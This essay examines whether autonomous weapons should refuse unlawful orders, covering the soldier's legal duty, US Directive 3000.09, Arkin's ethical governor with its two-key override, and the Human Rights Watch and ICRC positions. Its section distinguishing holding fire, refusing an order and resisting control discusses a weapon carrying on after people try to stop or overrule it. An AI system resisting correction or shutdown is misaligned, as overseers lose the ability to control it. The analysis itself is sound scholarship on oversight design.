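# Whether autonomous weapons should refuse unlawful orders

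## The soldier's duty to refuse, and where US policy places it

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Soldiers have a legal duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and since about 2007 roboticists, lawyers, governments and campaigners have argued over whether an autonomous weapon should do the same. They have given three main answers. The United States leaves the duty with the people who command and operate the weapon. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed building refusal into the machine. The campaign group Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want people to keep the decision to use force.

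On June 27, 1918, the German submarine U-86 torpedoed the *Llandovery Castle*, a Canadian hospital ship, off the coast of Ireland. Its commander, Helmut Patzig, sent most of his crew below and shelled the survivors' lifeboats with the help of the three men he kept on deck. Two of them, the lieutenants Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, stood trial in Leipzig in 1921. The German court held that Patzig's orders did not excuse them, because everybody, including the two lieutenants, knew that killing defenceless people in lifeboats was against the law. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* also uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

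Suppose Patzig had commanded an armed drone that finds and attacks its own targets, and had sent it after the lifeboats. Should the drone have attacked?

### What the law requires of soldiers

Because armies depend on obedience, the US *Manual for Courts-Martial* says that soldiers may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and that they disobey it at their own peril. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Soldiers on trial for something they were ordered to do can plead the order as a defence, unless they knew that it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. In 1973 the US Court of Military Appeals upheld the murder conviction of Lieutenant William Calley, who said that he had killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam on his captain's orders.

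International law has been stricter at times. The Allies' 1945 charter for the Nuremberg tribunal abolished the defence of superior orders and left such orders only as a possible ground for a milder sentence. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty behind the International Criminal Court, partly restored the defence. An order now excuses a defendant only if three conditions are met: the defendant had a legal obligation to obey, the defendant did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The United States has not joined the court, but its own rule for war crimes is much the same.

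This narrow duty covers flagrant cases such as the lifeboats, but it does not require every soldier to assess the legality of every strike. If a pilot's superiors have identified a building as a headquarters, and the pilot has no sign that families live there, the pilot can normally rely on the order to attack it. A weapon with the same duty would refuse flagrantly unlawful orders and little else. Checking every attack against the whole law of war (the rules on how armed conflict may be fought, also called international humanitarian law) would go far beyond what the law requires of a private.

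Three rules govern attacks. Distinction permits attacks only on fighters and military objects, and a related rule protects fighters who are out of the fight because they are wounded, shipwrecked or have surrendered. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

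The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions differ in how much judgment of context they need. Distinction can be nearly mechanical when the target is an incoming missile on a radar screen, but it is much harder when the target is a man with a rifle who may be a fighter or a farmer, or a wounded soldier who may still be fighting. Proportionality almost always calls for judgment, because lives and military advantage have no common unit and the advantage depends on a wider plan that the weapon's sensors can't observe. Precautions are difficult because they must be "feasible", which depends on the time available, the alternatives and the risk to one's own forces. A weapon could still take some precautions using its sensors, such as breaking off an attack when a bus drives into the target area. Clearly unlawful orders tend to need less judgment. A person can know that shelling lifeboats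 is a crime without weighing anything, but a machine would still have to recognise a lifeboat.

### Holding fire, refusing an order, resisting control

People use the word "refusal" for behaviours that have little in common, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from that.

A weapon can hold fire because a check fails, for example when the target has left the permitted area or the camera image does not match the approved type of vehicle. This involves no disagreement with a human, and engineers have long built such interlocks into munitions.

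A weapon refuses an order when a person instructs it to attack and it does not, because its software classifies the result as forbidden. This is the nearest machine equivalent of what Dithmar and Boldt should have done. Arkin's ethical governor, a software component that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules, was meant to produce this kind of refusal.

A weapon resists control when it carries on after a person tries to stop it, switch it off or overrule it. This differs from refusing an order, because a drone that refuses to attack and then circles harmlessly leaves its operators free to recall it, reprogram it or send something else. Resisting control takes those options away. Someone can therefore favour machines that refuse orders but oppose any that resist control, though people disagree about whether the two can be separated so neatly in practice.

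### The US answer

The *Law of War Manual* sets out the core of the US legal position. The rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on persons, and an inanimate object cannot have an obligation. The law therefore requires the person using a weapon to refrain from using it if they expect excessive civilian harm, but does not require the weapon to determine whether its target is military. The manual adds that the person's duty to take precautions may increase as the weapon's autonomous functions grow more sophisticated.

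There is a good argument for keeping the duty to refuse with people, as US policy does. The soldier's duty works, to the extent that it does, because soldiers can understand it, fear the penalty and answer for themselves in court. The judges in Leipzig could send two lieutenants to prison, but no court can imprison a drone. If the law placed the duty on the weapon, any commander could claim that the machine had checked the target and allowed the attack. This excuse would shift blame down to the equipment, as "I was ordered to" shifts it up to the superior. US policy rules out that excuse, because anyone who sends an autonomous weapon against lifeboats commits the same crime as Patzig, and an operator ordered to launch it must refuse, as a gunner must.

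The Pentagon turned this position into policy in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and reissued as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The core did not change between the two, as Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported for the department on the day of the reissue. The policy follows a weapon through its life:

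- Designers must build it so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must be able to see which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, and must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- Testers must try it under realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper from the body that does research for Congress, a system that changes its way of operating, for instance through machine learning, has to go through testing again.
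- Lawyers must review it for consistency with domestic and international law, the law of war in particular.
- Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different trio must approve them again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, among them supervised ones that defend bases and ships by shooting at incoming missiles and other objects.

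US policy then assigns the legal duty to people. "Persons who authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" these weapons are to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the applicable rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when force may be used.

One clause looks like a machine's duty to refuse. Under the 2023 text, testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon cannot do so, it will end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version was similar but mentioned only the time limit.

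This clause requires a weapon to hold fire when a check fails, but the check is against what the commander and operator intend, not against the law. If Patzig told his drone to destroy every boat within a kilometre of the wreck in the next hour, the drone would satisfy the clause by destroying them. It would have to stop or ask only if the boats drifted out of range or the hour ran out, and it would be asking Patzig. The clause therefore gives no protection against a weapon that carries out an unlawful order. It is still worth having because it guards against a weapon straying from a lawful one. Commanders who mean to obey the law set limits partly for legal reasons, and a weapon that stops at those limits will spare some people whom nobody meant to kill.

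The policy provisions neither require a weapon to refuse an unlawful order nor plainly forbid designing one that does. They leave much less room for a weapon that resists control. Besides the procedures for deactivation, the directive incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways.

### What counts as "appropriate"

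A policy that puts the whole duty on people needs to establish how much those people must decide. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the 2023 text and objected that neither it nor the earlier version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who determines it. They also objected that the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control", which in their view covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to keep a weapon in check. A Pentagon official told campaigners at a briefing in January 2023 that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that dropping it was cleaner.

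The government had already defended the word "appropriate" in an August 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It argued that the term is deliberately flexible because no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and functions of the same weapon. It also said that human judgment requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually.

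A ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile and a drone that searches a town for hours should not have to meet the same standard of human control, because any single standard would be too strict for the gun or too lax for the drone. But the Pentagon could still have set a minimum by naming situations in which a person must approve each individual target, most obviously attacks on human beings, and it did not. The directive allows autonomous weapons that target people, subject to the senior review.

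The 2012 text partly answers who determines the level, since senior reviewers had to confirm that a design left room for appropriate human judgment. Outsiders have had little chance to see them do it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, though under the 2012 rules the waiver did not cover the legal review. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Congress has since tightened its oversight by requiring an annual report on approvals and deployments through 2029 and a notice whenever the department grants a waiver. Not everyone reads the directive as a restraint. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the 2023 revision was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers".

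Even with better definitions, autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people who can refuse an unlawful order. Patzig needed three other men on deck, and each of them could have refused. A commander with an autonomous weapon may need only one operator, or none. The engineers, testers and lawyers who approved the weapon did their work years earlier and never hear the order, so they cannot refuse it. The United States keeps the duty to refuse on people, which preserves the argument about accountability because someone can still be put on trial. But with fewer people involved, there is less chance that anyone will stop the crime beforehand.

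### The directive in December 2026

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still treated the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 as current. On June 5 President Trump ordered a revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, so that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

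The 90 days ran out on September 3, but whether the Pentagon issued the update has not been confirmed. The order to revise the 2023 directive did not cancel it, so it remains in force unless a new one has replaced it. The department must by law notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, but the notice need not be public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a December 2 report on the Pentagon's plans, mentioned no new directive, but this is only weak evidence that there is none.

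On January 9 this year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. The dispute was more about future uses than present ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* found no public evidence that the department runs any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

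The June memorandum then made the principle general. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be steerable and controllable and to operate in accordance with applicable law, and it defines the chain of command as the line of authority that serves "a lawful objective". It has no provision for an unlawful order from the chain of command. A refusal would probably fit these terms if the government had specified and tested it, but probably not if a supplier had trained it into a model on its own initiative.

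The Pentagon is preparing to field far more of these weapons. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and the officials in charge set October 1, 2027 as the date for its initial operations in a November 30 memo. Vincent reports that the command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers.

If the duty rests with people and procedures, much depends on how well the department follows its own procedures, and the limited evidence is not reassuring. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether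 anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the guidelines are separate from Directive 3000.09 and less binding. But the office that helps teach the guidelines to the rest of the department had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February.

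## Arkin's case for a weapon that refuses

US policy relies on people to obey the law of war and to refuse orders that violate it. Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubts that people in combat do this reliably, and he wanted a second check inside the weapon. The US Army Research Office began funding his work on this in 2006. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) described an artificial "conscience" for robots that can "perhaps act more humanely than humans do under highly stressful conditions".

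Arkin compares robots with soldiers as they actually behave. Frightened soldiers shoot at people they have not identified, because waiting may get them killed. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain, even if it may be destroyed as a result. Soldiers also act out of anger, and under stress they fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin thinks this habit helps explain why the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He restated these reasons in a collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017). He added that future robots may have better sensors than people, combine information from more sources, and report crimes by the soldiers they work alongside.

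Arkin's test is whether such robots would follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. He does not say that they would be perfect, or that current robots could do all this. His test seems fair, since a weapon that kills fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces would be worth having even if it sometimes fails. But his reasons describe what robots might one day do, and taking away fear and anger removes only the human causes of error. Critics reply that machines cannot apply the law at all.

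The comparison also leaves out some of the worst crimes. Patzig shelled the lifeboats to leave no witnesses, not in a panic, and a calm machine would have served that purpose well. To prevent a crime like his, the machine would have to refuse the order.

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), Arkin, Wagner and Duncan asked whether a lethal autonomous agent has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answered with "an unequivocal yes". They based this on a soldier's duty to refuse such orders. "Unethical" here means contrary to the law of war or the rules of engagement, since those are the only ethics the software contains. They hold the people who designed, deployed and commanded the machine responsible for what it does, rather than the machine itself, because those people determined what it acted on. Arkin therefore agrees with the Pentagon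 about who stands trial, but unlike the Pentagon he wants the weapon, as well as people, to check whether an order is lawful.

### How the governor works

The ethical governor sits between the software that steers the robot's behaviour and the hardware that fires its weapons. Arkin took the name from the device that keeps a steam engine within a safe speed. Whenever the robot's controller proposes a lethal action, the governor goes through four steps:

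1. **Evidence.** It turns sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". Each identification carries a certainty score. If the score is below the mission's threshold, the weapon may not fire, though it may manoeuvre for a better look.
2. **Forbidding rules.** These come from the law of war, with some additions from the rules of engagement. If any one of them applies, the governor blocks the attack.
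3. **Obligating rules.** These come from the rules of engagement for the mission. At least one must apply, which means that the robot's orders require this attack.
4. **Weapon and release point.** The governor takes the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which it would destroy the target. It discards points that would break a forbidding rule and keeps the one with the least expected damage. If even that is too much for a target of this importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

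When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the rule responsible, so that the robot's planning software or a human commander can try something else. If an identified enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the robot is to treat him as a non-combatant and notify friendly forces to take him prisoner.

Arkin's robot may kill only when an attack is permitted and its orders also require it, which is an unusual restriction. Soldiers may fire at any lawful target their rules of engagement allow, but they may often choose to spare one. Arkin and colleagues wanted the restriction because it makes responsibility easier to trace, since the operator has to read every obligating rule before each mission and accept it by ticking a box. But the robot has no discretion to show mercy. Once an obligation applies and no prohibition does, it fires if it can find an acceptable shot, unless a person stops it.

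### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's group tested a prototype of the governor on a simulated drone armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. They set the drone's controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In the first simulation, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a kill zone, and the drone has identified them correctly. But one rule forbids attacking an identified target close to a cultural landmark, and the prototype counts the cemetery as one. The governor blocks the attack at the second step, without going on to weigh the damage. The scenario re-enacts a 2006 decision by American forces not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

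The rule is stricter than the law of war. The law protects important cultural property, which does not include every graveyard, and fighters do not become immune from attack by standing near it. An attack on them could still be unlawful if it would kill too many mourners, but the governor refused before assessing proportionality. So the attack that the prototype most clearly refused may well have been lawful. A commander could sensibly impose such a restriction through the rules of engagement, and it is much easier to code than the law itself, but the software labelled it as law.

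In the second simulation, an enemy convoy has stopped with a hospital to its west, a crowded block of flats to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. No rule forbids the attack itself, and one rule requires the drone to engage convoys. The governor then looks for a point where the drone can release its bomb. It rejects points where the bomb would damage the hospital, because the law-of-war rules forbid that, and points where it would damage the flats, because that would be too much harm for this target. It finds a point that spares both buildings and permits the drone to bomb the convoy, even though the blast may kill the people in the taxi.

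The taxi was acceptable under a table that compares the target's importance, which the designers call military necessity, with the expected collateral damage. The convoy rated 2 out of 5.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
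| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The designers said these values were purely hypothetical, so it would be unfair to treat the table as their account of proportionality. Still, any such table leaves the hardest judgment to whoever rates the target. In this one, a rating of 5 permits any amount of harm that falls under "high", so a commander who wants a strike badly enough could get it by rating the target a 5.

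The search for a weapon is also flawed, because it starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that passes. The prototype gave the bomb a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and a Hellfire missile 20%, but the bomb could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away and the missile only up to 20 feet. Because the bomb passed, the governor never evaluated the missile. A military lawyer applying the rule of precautions would at least have asked whether several missiles could destroy the convoy and spare the taxi.

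Both simulations also assume accurate identification of targets, which is probably the hardest part. The drone had correct information that the men were enemy fighters and that the vehicles were a military convoy. Arkin's group called accurate identification a major assumption of the research and expected that technology would eventually provide it. The governor can hold fire when certainty is low, but this gives no protection when a sensor misidentifies a target with high certainty.

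Neither simulation tested whether the governor would refuse a human order, because in both the robot's own controller proposed the attack. The design suggests that if Patzig had entered "destroy the lifeboats" as an obligating rule, a forbidding rule that protects the shipwrecked would have taken precedence and blocked the attack. But this would have worked only if someone had written the forbidding rule and the drone could recognise a lifeboat.

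### Overruling a refusal

A second component, the responsibility advisor, applies to the people who give the orders. Before a mission, it checks that the operator has authorization and up-to-date training. It then shows the obligations one at a time, followed by any prohibitions that have changed since the training, and finally prompts the operator to type their name to accept responsibility.

Arkin and colleagues tried the advisor on a case much closer to the lifeboats than either simulation. In a video from a real operation, an Apache helicopter fires on three men planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third, and the pilot is then instructed to kill the wounded man. For the test, a researcher playing a new user logged in to plan a similar drone mission, and the screen displayed the duties owed to prisoners. Displaying the rule has some value, because an operator who has just read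 it will find it harder to plead ignorance. But the researchers did not test whether a simulated drone would refuse the instruction.

The design does say what should happen if a person insists. The governor controls a variable called permission to fire, and an override flips it to the opposite value:

| Governor's setting | Operator override | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire | The refusal stands |
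| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | The operator commands fire despite the refusal |
| Fire | No | Can fire | The weapon is obliged to fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire | The operator stops the shot |

The same logic lets operators override the weapon in either direction, but the procedure deliberately makes it harder to reverse a refusal than to stop a shot. One operator can stop a shot at once from the console, without first reading an explanation. Reversing a refusal takes two people with separate codes, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first see each rule the shot would violate, with an explanation, and tick it off. The system then reports the override to higher authorities, and Arkin and colleagues wanted the report to reach military lawyers and international authorities as well. Once a refusal is overridden, they no longer regard the weapon as autonomous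 but as an extension of the people who overrode it, who take full responsibility.

To justify including an override, Arkin and colleagues drew on the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argues that a leader may have to break the law of war in the face of an imminent catastrophe and must then bear the guilt. They would let only humans make that choice. But they generally advised against using the override and thought "it may be wise to omit it entirely from the design", so that operators would have no opportunity to violate the law and the system could err only by not firing.

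An override makes the machine's duty to refuse weaker than a soldier's. Dithmar's duty would not have lapsed if a second officer had confirmed the order. Requiring two keys would not have protected the lifeboats, since Patzig had willing lieutenants. The automatic report might have done more to protect them, because he was trying to keep the sinking secret. Even without an override, two determined officers with the right access could presumably remove the rule itself, because two-key permission also allows changes to the stored law-of-war rules.

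### What people think of a robot that refuses

Arkin's project also included an online survey, which closed in October 2007. Moshkina and Arkin analysed 430 usable responses in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. Of these respondents, 59% agreed or strongly agreed that it is appropriate for a robot to refuse an unethical order from a human commander, while 9% disagreed and 16% strongly disagreed. Support was highest among the general public, at 66%, and lowest among people with policymaking experience, at 49%.

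These figures are weak evidence about the general population. Respondents volunteered after seeing notices in robotics newsletters, magazines and online groups, and more than half had experience in robotics research. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, and only 11% were women. The researchers also wrote to 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon and got 13 replies. Only 69 respondents had policymaking experience, so a few different answers would have turned their 49% into a majority.

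Moshkina and Arkin read the result as a sign that people may care more about a robot behaving ethically than about it staying under human control. But the question did not make respondents choose between the two. A robot can refuse an order without resisting human control, and respondents may have had that in mind. They could also accept refusal without accepting the robot itself. In the same survey, 56% objected to an autonomous robot taking human life in open warfare or covert operations. Some of them may have reasoned that if such a robot must exist, it should be able to refuse orders.

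Later polls have mostly measured opinion about the weapons rather than about refusal. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude surveys, cites a 2015 global online survey in which 67% wanted an international ban on all lethal autonomous weapons. It also cites a 2024 survey in Japan that found growing acceptance of autonomous military technology.

The best recent evidence on public attitudes is a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. A system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention rated lowest in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The question described a defence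 system, and an attacking one would probably have rated lower. People seem to be uneasy about these weapons without rejecting them outright, so a safeguard like Arkin's could change some minds, though the survey didn't test this.

### Attempts to build such checks since

In his 2017 chapter, Arkin wrote that ethical autonomy was still at a very early stage of basic research and that its use in battle was "likely a decade or two away". The obstacles he acknowledged were that ethical rules tend to be abstract and open to interpretation, and that they can conflict in a particular situation. By then his group had adapted the governor to a small robot that steps in when relations between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers go wrong.

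No military has publicly reported putting a governor like Arkin's on a weapon. The closest work at a military institution seems to be research at the US Naval Postgraduate School that Arkin described in the same chapter. Researchers there gave unmanned undersea vehicles constraints that the software checks during a mission, and tested whether the vehicles could complete a search while staying out of prohibited areas. This is a useful safeguard, but staying out of an area is far simpler than judging whether a person is a lawful target.

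The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2024), has since announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Recipients include Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said the agency did not know whether developing such benchmarks was possible. The programme page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, rules out developing autonomous systems or algorithms for them, so the programme will not directly produce a governor. It also makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work. Like the clause on operator intentions in Directive 3000.09, this does nothing to stop a commander such as Patzig.

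Kitware, one of the seven contractors, helped produce an early benchmark. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated quadrotor that searches for military assets, such as a mobile radar, and reports them. They broke down five principles for responsible AI into 135 things a simulator can record, and scored each by the difficulty of the conditions. In their worked example, spotting a vehicle, the difficulty depends on daylight, rain, fog and altitude. Such tests could check the assumption about identification on which Arkin's governor depends, but a drone could do well on that example without having to refuse anything. Diller and colleagues also complain that existing guardrails often block unsafe behaviour without offering an override or an understandable reason. Arkin's governor gives reasons, but half of that complaint would still apply to the version without an override.

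Other researchers are working on parts of the problem. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an autonomous weapon may act only if it can positively distinguish targets from non-targets. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 commercial language models on 519 questions drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation, and found critical gaps. These models answer questions rather than fire weapons, but a language model might one day interpret rules that Arkin's programmers had to reduce to true-or-false statements. On these results, replacing those statements with a language model would be risky.

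The most recent proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), gives commanders a role again. It would turn rules of engagement into clauses that software checks before each act, and would permit force only when every designated officer's checks allow it. It leaves lethal weapons to a later paper.

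## The case for leaving the decision to humans

Arkin wanted to improve a machine's decision to fire, but Human Rights Watch thinks a machine should not make that decision at all. *Losing Humanity*, which the group published with Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic in November 2012, called on governments to ban the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons", including those whose human supervisor has no real chance to intervene. As a warning, it cited an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells and reportedly gives its operator half a second to overrule it.

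In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch and the clinic made their demand more detailed. They called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and regulate all others. They consider control meaningful if operators understand how the weapon works and can intervene, and if there are limits on where, for how long and against what it operates. Human Rights Watch's position has changed less than its wording. A ship's anti-missile gun could probably meet this standard, and in 2012 the group had already kept such guns out of its proposed ban by calling them "automatic".

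Human Rights Watch argues that machines cannot reliably apply distinction and proportionality, and that Arkin's governor does not solve this. It also argues that a government could switch the governor off, and that rulers with robot armies would no longer have to worry that their troops might refuse to fire on their own people. The first two claims are partly predictions about technology and could turn out wrong, but the other two would hold even if Arkin had built everything he described.

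### Toy guns and school buses

Fighters in many recent wars wear no uniform, so soldiers have to identify them by their conduct, which often means working out what they intend. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine without emotions could do this. It gives the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The group argues that a human soldier would recognise her fear and the children's game and hold fire, while a robot might register one person running towards it and two armed individuals.

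Its example for proportionality is an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. As cars come and go, and perhaps a school bus drives into the scene, the aircraft would have to keep revising its estimate of civilian deaths and weigh it against the military value of killing the leader, which can also change from moment to moment. Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available, and the group does not believe that programmers can reproduce the judgment that standard requires.

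Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, replied to arguments of this kind in a 2023 article on the concept of "the human" in critiques of autonomous weapons. He argued that the critics compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger in check. Psychological research describes a much less reliable soldier, who may well shoot at the mother. In 2025 Human Rights Watch acknowledged that soldiers and police officers also violate people's rights, "sometimes egregiously", but answered that people, unlike machines, can understand and respect the rights of others.

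Heller has the stronger argument on civilian deaths. If a machine shot fewer mothers than soldiers do, its lack of understanding would be a poor reason to prefer the soldiers. But although he corrects the standard of comparison, he doesn't show that any machine meets it.

The governor helps less than it appears to. Human Rights Watch, borrowing another writer's phrase, called it the "most comprehensive architecture" on offer, but still thought that a robot equipped with it would break the law. In the toy gun example, if the sensors identified two armed fighters, the governor would correctly apply its rules to a false description. The governor's algorithm judges proportionality by balancing quantities, and the group objected that the legal test involves more than that.

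The group also predicted that armies would field autonomous weapons before anyone had perfected the software to make them lawful. So far that looks right. The Pentagon has moved ahead with plans to field the weapons in large numbers, and no one has reported any use of Arkin's governor outside the laboratory.

Michael Schmitt, then a law professor at the US Naval War College, argued in a 2013 reply to the critics that a ban would not follow even if Human Rights Watch were right about the machines' limits. *Losing Humanity* quotes him on how hard proportionality is to apply, but he rejected its conclusion. The law of war already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A weapon that cannot tell fighters from civilians may still be lawful where there are no civilians, as in a desert or on the open sea, and a commander who releases it in a town is already breaking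 the law. On this view, a ban would change the law only by prohibiting uses that are now lawful.

Schmitt's argument is legally sound, but it depends on governments to examine their own weapons honestly. According to Human Rights Watch, US military lawyers reportedly saw no need to review the Predator drone when it first carried Hellfire missiles, because the drone and the missile had each passed a separate review. Landmines are also a difficult precedent for his argument. Existing law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks, but states still added special restrictions on mines, and many of them later abandoned that approach and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC relies on this history in its main legal paper on the subject, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

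### Troops who will not fire

Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, thought it unlikely that engineers would one day program robots to apply the Geneva Conventions, and added that "unscrupulous governments could opt to turn the ethical switch off".

This is a strong objection to relying on the governor, because Arkin's design already includes an override and a government that builds its own weapons could leave the governor out. But a ruler who would remove the governor would presumably also ignore a treaty. Inspectors would have trouble catching him in either case, since the difference between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may be mostly software. A ban does have one practical advantage. It also binds the countries that make and sell weapons, so a dictator who cannot build autonomous drones himself would find them harder to buy.

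Malinowski worried more about what such a ruler could do. He listed leaders who failed to take or keep power because their troops would not fire on the people: the communist plotters in Moscow in 1991, Slobodan Milosevic in Serbia, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia. Then he imagined Syria's Bashar al-Assad with drones programmed to kill protest leaders, or to fire on any gathering of more than five people. Assad would have "an army that will never refuse an order, no matter how immoral". Human Rights Watch developed the point in *Shaking the Foundations*, a 2014 study of policing, and added in 2025 that fear of such weapons could keep people from protesting.

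Human Rights Watch wants to keep humans in the army because they can refuse inhumane orders, an ability Arkin wants to build into robots. *Losing Humanity* objects that robots "would have to follow orders no matter how inhumane they were", but this would be false of a robot with a working governor. The argument that robot armies would help dictators therefore depends on the governor having an off switch. Without one, a robot that refused to fire on a crowd would be an obstacle to Assad, as a soldier who refused would be.

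There are still reasons to trust human refusal more. The ability to refuse is spread over thousands of people, and nobody can turn it off from a console. It also does not depend on legal analysis. Malinowski mentions morality, empathy, revulsion, loyalty to a community and fear of punishment, any of which can lead a soldier who has never read the Geneva Conventions to refuse an order.

The human restraint that Human Rights Watch wants to preserve is real, but it is unreliable, as Heller's argument would lead one to expect, and it can come very late. Dithmar and Boldt obeyed their orders on U-86. Malinowski wrote that even Assad's troops must have a breaking point, but enough of them kept fighting, with Russian and Iranian help, to hold him in power for about twelve more years. He fell in December 2024, when his army largely stopped resisting.

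### The ICRC's limits

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons, those that are unpredictable and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The restrictions would limit the types of target, the area, duration and scale of an operation, and the situations of use, so that the weapons operate only where there are no civilians. People would have to supervise the weapons and be able to step in and deactivate them. According to Al-Monitor (2026), an ICRC official named Gisel repeated in August 2026 that the organisation was seeking bans on those two categories only.

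Like the Pentagon, the ICRC holds that the law of war binds people, not machines, but it draws a much stricter conclusion. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what, when, or where it will strike. That person must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and time in which it is active. Nobody can do this unless tight limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

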